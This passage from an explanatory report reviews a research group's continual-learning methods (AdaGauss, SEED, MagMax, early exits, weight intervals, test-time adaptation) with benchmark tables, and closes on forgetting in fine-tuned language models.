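$$L_{AC} = -\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\min(a_i, 1)$$

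The numbers $a_i$ are the diagonal of the Cholesky factor of the batch's covariance matrix, a triangular matrix that gives the covariance when multiplied by its own transpose. Each $a_i$ is the standard deviation left in feature $i$ after subtracting what features 1 to $i-1$ predict linearly. If feature $i$ only repeats earlier ones, $a_i$ is zero. The loss rewards each feature for adding new variation, until $a_i$ reaches a limit of 1. Much higher limits reduced classification accuracy. The loss lowered the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance along independent directions from about 120,000 to about 84.

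Once the extractor has finished training, the program updates the old Gaussians.

1. It trains another small network, the adapter, to predict an image's new features from its old ones, using the new task's images and the anti-collapse loss.
2. It draws 10,000 random points from each old class's Gaussian and passes them through the adapter.
3. It computes the mean and covariance of the resulting points, stores them as the class's new Gaussian, and discards the adapter.

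The first step is the weak point because the adapter is trained without old images. If the new task contains saxophones and violins, the change in the features of pianos has to be estimated from those. Errors can also accumulate, since classes from the first of ten tasks go through nine such updates. Still, on ImageNet-Subset the updated Gaussians were closer to the true ones than with EFC's correction, with about 29% less error in the means and 39% less in the covariances.

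On CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, AdaGauss had a last accuracy of 46.1%, and EFC 43.6%. With twenty tasks the lead grew, to 37.8% against 32.2%. On ImageNet-Subset, AdaGauss scored 51.1% in ten tasks and 42.6% in twenty, and EFC 47.4% and 35.8%. The researchers also removed or replaced parts of the method, with these last accuracies in per cent for ten tasks:

| Version of AdaGauss | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-Subset |
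|---|---|---|
| Complete | 46.1 | 51.1 |
| Covariances not updated | 42.9 | 48.0 |
| Variances only, no links between features | 41.1 | 45.5 |
| No anti-collapse loss | 40.2 | 46.7 |
| Nearest class mean, no covariances | 36.4 | 41.5 |
| Means not updated | 24.6 | 23.9 |

Without the anti-collapse loss, the program could not invert the matrices, so that version adds a constant to the variances. Updating the means is by far the most important step. The covariance update, the paper's main novelty, adds about three points.

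Magistri, Trinci and colleagues (2025), in *EFC++*, tested the value of accurate Gaussians more directly. Their improved version of EFC scored 47.5% on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks. With the true means and covariances, computed from old images that a real system would no longer have, it scored only 49.3%. Even a perfect update would therefore have left the method more than twenty points below joint training, which reached 71.0% with the same type of network.

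The remaining gap probably comes more from the features than from the stored statistics. Rypeść and colleagues point to a similar limit in AdaGauss. Cross-entropy separates only the current task's classes, so old classes can start to overlap with each other and with new ones. An adapter can track how the old classes move, but it cannot reverse the overlap.

### Correcting an outdated teacher

The teacher in distillation can go out of date too. In *Adapt Your Teacher*, Szatkowski, Pyla and colleagues (2023) traced part of the problem to the averages and variances that batch normalisation stores for rescaling features. The frozen teacher keeps the values from the old task while the student's values follow the new data. The two networks' outputs then differ partly because of the rescaling, and training changes the student's weights needlessly to compensate.

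To fix this, they also let the teacher's stored averages and variances update on the new data, while its weights stay frozen. With a standard form of distillation, average incremental accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 42.5% to 45.3% over ten tasks, and from 31.9% to 37.1% over twenty. The benefit also grew when the researchers added stronger noise to the images in every other task. This is modest evidence that the method is robust to changing inputs, and it is more direct than results on new classes alone.

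The remedy takes little computation, but it doesn't always help. When the first of eleven tasks contained half of ImageNet-100's classes, the remedy slightly reduced accuracy for all four forms of distillation tested. A teacher trained on half the classes already has averages that suit the rest fairly well.

### Later rankings

In comparisons from 2025, SEED performed better than most exemplar-free methods but well below the best. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested it against their own method, DCNet, in *On the Discrimination and Consistency for Exemplar-Free Class Incremental Learning*. DCNet protects the parts of the network that earlier tasks use and gives each class its own direction in the latent space, at right angles to the others. The table shows last accuracies in per cent from their paper and from those of Rypeść and colleagues and Magistri and colleagues.

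| Method | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | ImageNet-Subset, 10 tasks | ImageNet-Subset, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFC | 43.6 | 32.2 | 47.4 | 35.8 |
| AdaGauss | 46.1 | 37.8 | 51.1 | 42.6 |
| EFC++ | 47.5 | 33.7 | 53.9 | 40.9 |
| SEED | 51.4 | 42.9 | 55.2 | 45.8 |
| DCNet | 65.4 | 58.4 | 67.8 | 50.3 |

The three papers report the same scores for EFC, which makes comparing their results somewhat more reliable, but their training procedures differ. DCNet was trained for 700 passes over CIFAR-100, and AdaGauss for 200. Wang and colleagues did not test AdaGauss, and the main comparisons in *EFC++* include neither AdaGauss nor SEED. In the published results, EFC++ scores higher than AdaGauss with ten tasks and lower with twenty.

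The AdaGauss paper leaves SEED out of its comparisons, although the same group developed SEED and it scores higher than AdaGauss throughout the results here. There is a reason to leave it out, since SEED uses five networks and AdaGauss uses one. But this means that the paper's description of its results as "state-of-the-art" applies only to methods of similar size.

DCNet's lead also dates partly from 2022. Wang and colleagues built the method on HAT+CSI, a combination from that year that alone scored 63.3% on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. Neither the SEED paper nor the AdaGauss paper compares its method with HAT+CSI on class-incremental learning.

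### Frozen features

Freezing the extractor and fitting a simple classifier to its features avoids drift, but accuracy then depends on what the extractor learned beforehand. Magistri and colleagues tested FeCAM, which takes this approach, on CIFAR-100. When the first task held half the classes and ten more tasks split the rest, FeCAM's accuracy after the last task was 62.1%, and EFC++'s was 62.2%. With ten equal tasks, FeCAM fell to 37.6%, ten points behind EFC++. With a large first task, AdaGauss scored 55.4% to FeCAM's 59.9%, though its developers had not tuned its settings for that case.

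AdaGauss outperformed methods that freeze their features even after pre-training on a large dataset, which should also favour frozen features. Rypeść and colleagues started from a small network pre-trained on ImageNet and tested methods on 200 bird species split into ten tasks. Three methods that freeze the extractor after the first task scored between 37% and 46%, while AdaGauss scored 55.8%. Telling similar birds apart apparently requires features that general pre-training does not supply.

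This may not hold for larger pre-trained models. With a small vision transformer, a newer type of network, AdaGauss rose to 68.2% on the birds in ten tasks, but in twenty it reached only 48.9%, barely above the older network's 47.4%. Repeated training may have eroded the transformer's better features. The paper doesn't compare these results with a frozen transformer, which would have been the more demanding test. In *LibContinual*, a software library for comparing continual methods, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe work built on pre-trained models as a promising direction for the field. Many methods of this kind keep the main network frozen and train only small additions.

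### The case for keeping no examples

SEED, AdaGauss and *Adapt Your Teacher* all follow the exemplar-free rule, and their papers justify it by privacy and limited storage. The storage argument is easy to check. A covariance matrix is symmetric, so with 64 features, as in AdaGauss, a class needs

$$64 + \frac{64 × 65}{2} = 2{,}144$$

numbers. (The formula in the AdaGauss paper omits the diagonal of the matrix, while the one in the SEED paper includes it.) At four bytes per number, a class takes 8,576 bytes, and 100 classes take about 0.86 megabytes. An uncompressed CIFAR image takes 3,072 bytes, so the Gaussian costs less than three pictures per class.

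Storing no examples saves memory, but only a little. Methods that store examples usually keep 2,000 images, which take up about 6 megabytes for CIFAR-100. SEED's Gaussians alone take about 3.4 megabytes over ten tasks, because each expert needs its own set. Magistri and colleagues estimate that storing full covariance matrices for 100 classes with 512 features takes about 100 megabytes, roughly two thirds of the size of the entire CIFAR-100 training set, though they note that approximations can reduce this considerably.

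The argument is stronger for larger pictures. An uncompressed ImageNet picture at the usual training size takes about 150 kilobytes, roughly seventeen times as much as a 64-feature Gaussian. Two thousand such pictures take about 300 megabytes, which could matter on a small device but hardly on a server. Wang and colleagues calculate that 297 of these pictures take as much memory as the network. Li and colleagues propose allowing every method the same number of megabytes, whether it stores images, features or extra weights. This seems fairer than banning one kind of storage and leaving the others unlimited.

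Storing images does not guarantee better accuracy either. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, eight methods that stored 2,000 images scored between 51.4% and 64.5% on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. SEED matched the weakest of them, and DCNet beat all eight without storing any images.

Privacy is the better reason for the rule, since a mean and covariance reveal much less than the images. But they still come from personal data, and if a class contains only a few people, or just one as in face recognition, its mean may be close to an individual's features. Some rival methods even train a generator to produce synthetic examples of old classes using only the classifier.

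The SEED and AdaGauss papers do not test whether an attacker could recover personal information from the stored Gaussians, and they offer no mathematical guarantee against it. Their methods meet a rule against keeping images, but this does not show that they protect the privacy of the people in those images.

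## Continual learning in pre-trained and deployed models

Most of the group's class-incremental methods train small networks from scratch. Engineers today more often start from a large pre-trained model, and might have to keep it working after release as its inputs change. The group has studied both situations, as well as ways to save computation and put a firm limit on forgetting.

### Merging the changes from successive tasks

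In *MagMax*, Marczak, Twardowski and colleagues (2024) started from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with text. CLIP can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with the names of the classes. The researchers further trained (fine-tuned) its image network on one task after another, each time continuing from the weights from the previous task.

Nothing in this training prevents forgetting. The remedy comes afterwards, when the program subtracts the original weights $θ_0$ from the weights after each task, $θ_t$. The difference, $τ_t = θ_t - θ_0$, is called a task vector. For each weight $p$, the program finds the task vector with the largest change in either direction and adds half of that change to the original weight:

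$$θ^p = θ_0^p + \tfrac{1}{2}τ_k^p, \qquad k = \arg\max_t |τ_t^p|$$

Here is an invented example with three weights and two tasks. Both changes are measured from the original weight.

| Original weight | Change after task 1 | Change after task 2 | Change kept | Merged weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | +0.40 | +0.10 | +0.40 | 1.20 |
| 0.80 | −0.10 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.55 |
| −0.30 | +0.20 | +0.30 | +0.30 | −0.15 |

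Training on the second task had undone most of the first weight's change, and merging restores it. Besides the original model, the program stores only the latest weights and the largest changes so far, so memory use does not grow with the number of tasks.

The method assumes that the largest weight changes matter most. To check this, Marczak and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on CIFAR-100 and then discarded some of the changes. Keeping the largest 20% gave about the same accuracy as keeping them all, whereas a random selection had to include more than 60% to match that accuracy.

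Across fourteen class-incremental tests on everyday objects, birds and cars, MagMax averaged 74.5% accuracy after the final task. Learning without forgetting averaged 72.4%, joint training 87.4%, and the baseline, CLIP without fine-tuning, 67.2%. MagMax closed just over a third of the gap between the baseline and joint training. It did much worse on some of the harder tests. On car models split into twenty tasks, it scored 65.8%, about one point more than the baseline, while joint training reached 88.2%.

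Pre-training accounts for much of the accuracy. Without further training, CLIP scored 66.9% on CIFAR-100. This is slightly higher than the score DCNet, the best of the exemplar-free methods compared earlier, reached after training on all ten tasks. MagMax raised CLIP's score to 80.4%.

MagMax's rule of keeping the largest change matters less than the method's name suggests. When the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of CLIP for each task, the rule scored 71.2% on average, slightly below plain weight averaging (71.8%). Fine-tuning in sequence raised weight averaging to 73.1%. It raised TIES, an older merging method that discards small changes and resolves conflicts in their direction, to 74.4%, nearly the same as MagMax. The rule helped more on eight unrelated datasets, where it beat the other merging methods by about three points. *How to Merge Your Multimodal Models Over Time?* (2024),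 a study on 63 datasets, also found that the merging technique matters far less than which weights each task starts from and which model is deployed.

The main MagMax results omit an obvious comparison with sequential fine-tuning without merging. In a separate test, sequential fine-tuning alone lost 25.7 points on the first task, while MagMax lost 9.8. But Hiroshima, Uchida and Shirakawa (2026), who built *Tunable MAGMAX* on the original code, found a much smaller benefit. In four settings on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R (a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects), MagMax beat sequential fine-tuning by at most one percentage point. Each of their tests used images from only two or three tasks, so the benefit over all classes may be larger.

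Their own version lets the user decide how many weights each task contributes, so the model can be adapted without retraining. With a small labelled sample from the setting where the model would be used, it raised accuracy on CIFAR-100, split into twenty tasks, from 77% to 81%.

MagMax has no clear advantage when the classes stay the same but the image style changes. On DomainNet, with one style per task, it scored 69.0%, compared with 69.7% for Learning without Forgetting and 70.7% for a standard penalty on weight change. On ImageNet-R, MagMax led by 0.6 points.

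### Answering from an earlier layer

Szatkowski and colleagues studied how forgetting differs between a network's layers. Their paper on auxiliary classifiers appeared at ICML 2025, according to LAMP, van de Weijer's research group. They trained a network on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks, and compared its features for the first task's images before and after each later task. Features in the early layers changed little and those in the last layers changed most, even with methods that protect against forgetting.

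They then attached six extra classifiers to the middle layers. When the network was trained without any protection against forgetting, at least one of these was more accurate than the final classifier on every task except the latest. Each classifier also recognised some images that all the others got wrong, so combining them could improve accuracy further.

The extra classifiers also allow an early exit. Suppose the user sets a confidence threshold of 90%. If the first classifier gives a picture a 60% chance of being a guitar, the program continues. If the second gives it a 93% chance of being a violin, the program answers "violin" and skips the remaining layers. If no classifier reaches the threshold, the program uses the most confident answer. Ordinary early-exit networks use the last classifier's answer in this case, but in continual learning the last classifier may have forgotten the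 most.

Szatkowski and colleagues added these classifiers to ten existing training methods. When every picture went through the whole network, average last accuracy rose from 29.4% to 33.6% on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, and from 37.8% to 41.6% on ImageNet-100. Accuracy rose from 10.2% to 19.1% with the penalty on weight change, but by only 0.7 points with learning without forgetting, which is within the variation between runs. The best result on CIFAR-100 was 46.2%, about five points below SEED on the same split, and came from a method that stores 2,000 examples.

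The savings in computation are more convincing. With early exits, the tested methods matched their original accuracy using 50–70% of the computation on CIFAR-100 and 40–70% on ImageNet-100. The paper's conclusion gives a saving of "up to 70%", but these figures support 60% at most. The extra classifiers add only 2–3% to the computation for a full pass through the network. This fits the zero-waste idea well, but the researchers counted only arithmetic operations during use and did not measure energy or the extra resources needed for training.

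### A guaranteed limit on forgetting

Trzciński and seven co-authors proposed a hard limit on forgetting in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022). A penalty on weight change only discourages forgetting. After training on a task, their method gives each weight an interval and shrinks the intervals until the network would classify enough of the training images correctly with any weights inside them. Later training must keep every weight within its interval, and each new task's intervals must lie inside the previous ones.

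Checking every combination of weights would be impossible, so the program calculates with ranges. If an input of 2 is multiplied by a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, the result lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The program carries such ranges through all the layers to the class scores. If the lowest possible score for "guitar" is above the highest possible score for every other class, the network will classify that picture as a guitar with any weights within their ranges.

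Let $Θ_j$ be the set of weights allowed after task $j$, and $A_j$ the share of task $j$'s training images that pass this test. After a later task $k$, the allowed set $Θ_k$ lies inside $Θ_j$, so

$$\min_{θ∈Θ_k} \text{acc}_j(θ) \;\geq\; \min_{θ∈Θ_j} \text{acc}_j(θ) \;\geq\; A_j$$

where $\text{acc}_j$ is accuracy on task $j$'s training images. The user chooses how much accuracy to protect. In one experiment the network reached 95.3% on its first task. Protecting 95% of that guarantees an accuracy of at least 0.95 × 95.3% ≈ 90.5% from then on.

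The guarantee applies only to the training images. Wołczyk and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that must not forget how to drive in snow after learning new skills in summer. Their method would protect its answers on the snowy images it trained on, but not on new ones. The method also rules out batch normalisation, which most modern image networks use, because the stored averages can change later. The program estimates $A_j$ from the last few batches, so in practice the figure is approximate.

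The table shows average accuracy in per cent after five tasks.

| Benchmark and setting | Weight intervals | Learning without forgetting | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, task-incremental | 98.9 | 97.0 | 99.7 |
| MNIST, domain-incremental | 77.8 | 82.8 | 99.0 |
| MNIST, class-incremental | 40.7 | 49.4 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-10, task-incremental | 72.6 | 93.0 | 93.1 |
| CIFAR-10, domain-incremental | 69.5 | 77.0 | 90.5 |
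| CIFAR-10, class-incremental | 19.1 | 13.9 | 82.7 |

The method works well on MNIST when the network is given the task each picture comes from. On class-incremental CIFAR-10 it scored highest of all the continual methods tested, but its score was only 19.1%, below the 20% that a network would get by recognising the last task perfectly and nothing else. A stricter guarantee leaves less room to learn new tasks.

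### Adapting to unlabelled data

After deployment, a model encounters new conditions, and no one labels the data. In test-time adaptation, the model keeps training on these unlabelled inputs, usually with its own predictions as a guide. Training on wrong predictions can produce more of them, and the model can also forget what it learned from real labels.

In *AR-TTA*, Sójka, Twardowski and colleagues (2023) tested such methods on driving data. CLAD-C contains real driving images in chronological order, and SHIFT-C contains simulated streets in different weather and times of day. Earlier studies had mostly used ordinary photographs with artificial damage such as noise or blur, as in CIFAR10-C and ImageNet-C. The table compares accuracy in per cent for an unadapted model and four methods. TENT makes the model's predictions more confident, EATA does the same but skips unreliable and redundant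 images, and RMT keeps all the original training data for replay.

| Method | CIFAR10-C | ImageNet-C | CLAD-C | SHIFT-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 56.5 | 18.1 | 81.3 | 93.5 |
| TENT | 76.7 | 29.2 | 71.5 | 82.7 |
| EATA | 78.2 | 31.5 | 71.1 | 85.1 |
| RMT | 83.1 | 30.5 | 75.3 | 95.9 |
| AR-TTA | 78.8 | 32.0 | 83.7 | 94.8 |

All four methods helped with artificial damage, but TENT and EATA made the model about ten points worse on real driving data, mainly because of batch normalisation. Both methods recalculate its averages from each batch, which here was only ten pictures. Consecutive pictures from a drive look alike, so ten of them give a poor estimate. Recalculating the averages this way, with no other adaptation, lowered accuracy on CLAD-C from 81.3% to 71.1%.

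AR-TTA has three parts.

- A student network learns from the predictions of a teacher, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the student's.
- The program blends each new picture with one of 2,000 stored, labelled training pictures, and blends their labels in the same proportion.
- Batch normalisation uses a mixture of the original averages and those of the current batch, with more weight on the current batch when the two differ a lot.

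On CLAD-C, the third part accounts for the gain. Adding it to the teacher and student alone raised accuracy from 71.1% to 83.8%, and the complete method scored 83.7%. The stored pictures seemed to help with rare classes, though those results varied a lot between runs.

AR-TTA's results are the group's best evidence of robustness to realistic change, but its gains over the unadapted model are modest, at 2.4 points on CLAD-C and 1.3 on SHIFT-C. Most of the gain on CLAD-C came at night, when accuracy rose from 71.2% to 75.7%. AR-TTA also took about eight times as long as the unadapted model to process 10,000 images, and it needs stored examples, which the group's exemplar-free methods avoid.

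### Tuning without labels

Test-time adaptation depends heavily on its settings, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. Researchers can report the settings that score best on labelled test data, but an engineer with only unlabelled data can't choose settings this way. In *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), including Trzciński, examined how much this limitation matters by running seven methods on five datasets. They chose the settings by five criteria that need no test labels, such as the confidence of the predictions or accuracy on data like the model's original training data.

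EATA ranked second and TENT sixth when the researchers used test labels to choose settings, but TENT did better than EATA under four of the five label-free criteria. On ImageNet-C, the unadapted model scored 18.0%. EATA scored 36.0% with the best settings, 28.9% with the settings that worked best on the original data, and 2.0% with the settings that gave the most confident predictions. Choosing by confidence can fail because a model can become very confident by giving the same answer to every picture.

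Settings that worked at first could also fail later. When the test sequence was ten times longer, TENT's accuracy on CIFAR-100-C fell to 28.7% with settings chosen on another dataset, compared with 60.4% with the best settings. Labelling just 100 test images usually brought accuracy within one percentage point of the best possible.

Only MEMO was robust to every way of choosing settings. It returns to the original model after each image, so it cannot forget, but it learns nothing lasting. It was also about ten times slower than the other methods. For now, the most dependable way to adapt a deployed model may be to avoid continual learning.

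AR-TTA was not among the seven methods, but Cygert and colleagues cite it as one of the papers that report their final settings without an explanation of how they were chosen. Its 2.4-point gain on real driving data could therefore shrink or disappear under realistic tuning. To the group's credit, three of AR-TTA's four authors, including Trzciński, joined Sójka in publishing a study that raises this doubt about their own method.

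### Language models in 2026

Large language models have made forgetting a practical problem for many more developers. After pre-training on text, a model usually goes through several more rounds of training to learn to follow instructions, reason better or refuse harmful requests. Each round can make the model worse at what it learned earlier.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review the evidence in *Continual Learning in Transition*. Luo and colleagues found that reasoning, reading comprehension and specialist knowledge all declined as instruction training went on, and that larger models declined more, at least between one and seven billion weights. In tests with the TRACE benchmark, training on new tasks also eroded instruction following and safety training. But Zheng and colleagues showed that some of the lost ability is recoverable, because a model may still have the knowledge and only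 have stopped applying it to the task. Freezing the early layers largely prevented this. That is a little surprising, because in image networks the early layers were already the most stable.

According to Hou and colleagues, models forget less when they learn from answers they generated themselves, as in reinforcement learning, than when they copy answers from a fixed dataset. Copying tends to change a model's original behaviour more.

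Some remedies, such as replay, are familiar. Ibrahim and colleagues mixed a little of the original text into continued pre-training and adjusted the learning rate, which kept forgetting close to negligible in models with up to ten billion weights. Privacy and storage are weaker objections to replay here because developers often still have the original text. Other systems store new knowledge outside the weights, in searchable memories or libraries of reusable skills, so they can learn without overwriting what the model already knows. Researchers are also trying new architectures. *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* (2026) reports less forgetting with a design loosely based on the brain.

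MagMax is the group's method most clearly connected to this work. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) compares it with other ways to keep a language model safe when a user fine-tunes it. The paper treats safety training as the first task and the user's data as the second, and MagMax keeps the larger of the two changes to each weight. Other model-merging methods have developed separately. *RECALL* (2025) showed that LLaMA-2-7B, a model with seven billion weights, gradually lost earlier abilities when trained on five tasks in turn, and proposed merging models according to how similar their internal features are. *AIMMerging* (2025) combines merging with stored data, which it uses to detect forgetting during training.

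Trzciński's recent papers on language models are mainly about safety. dblp lists a 2025 preprint on whether these models can recognise unsafe requests, and Cygert's publication page lists a paper on efficient moderation at ICML 2026. Szatkowski and Bartosz Wójcik, who have both worked with Trzciński on early exits, co-wrote both papers. Trzciński is not an author of the 2025 merging paper mentioned earlier, or of the newer test-time adaptation paper on Cygert's page, *Subspace Optimization for Backpropagation-Free Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026).
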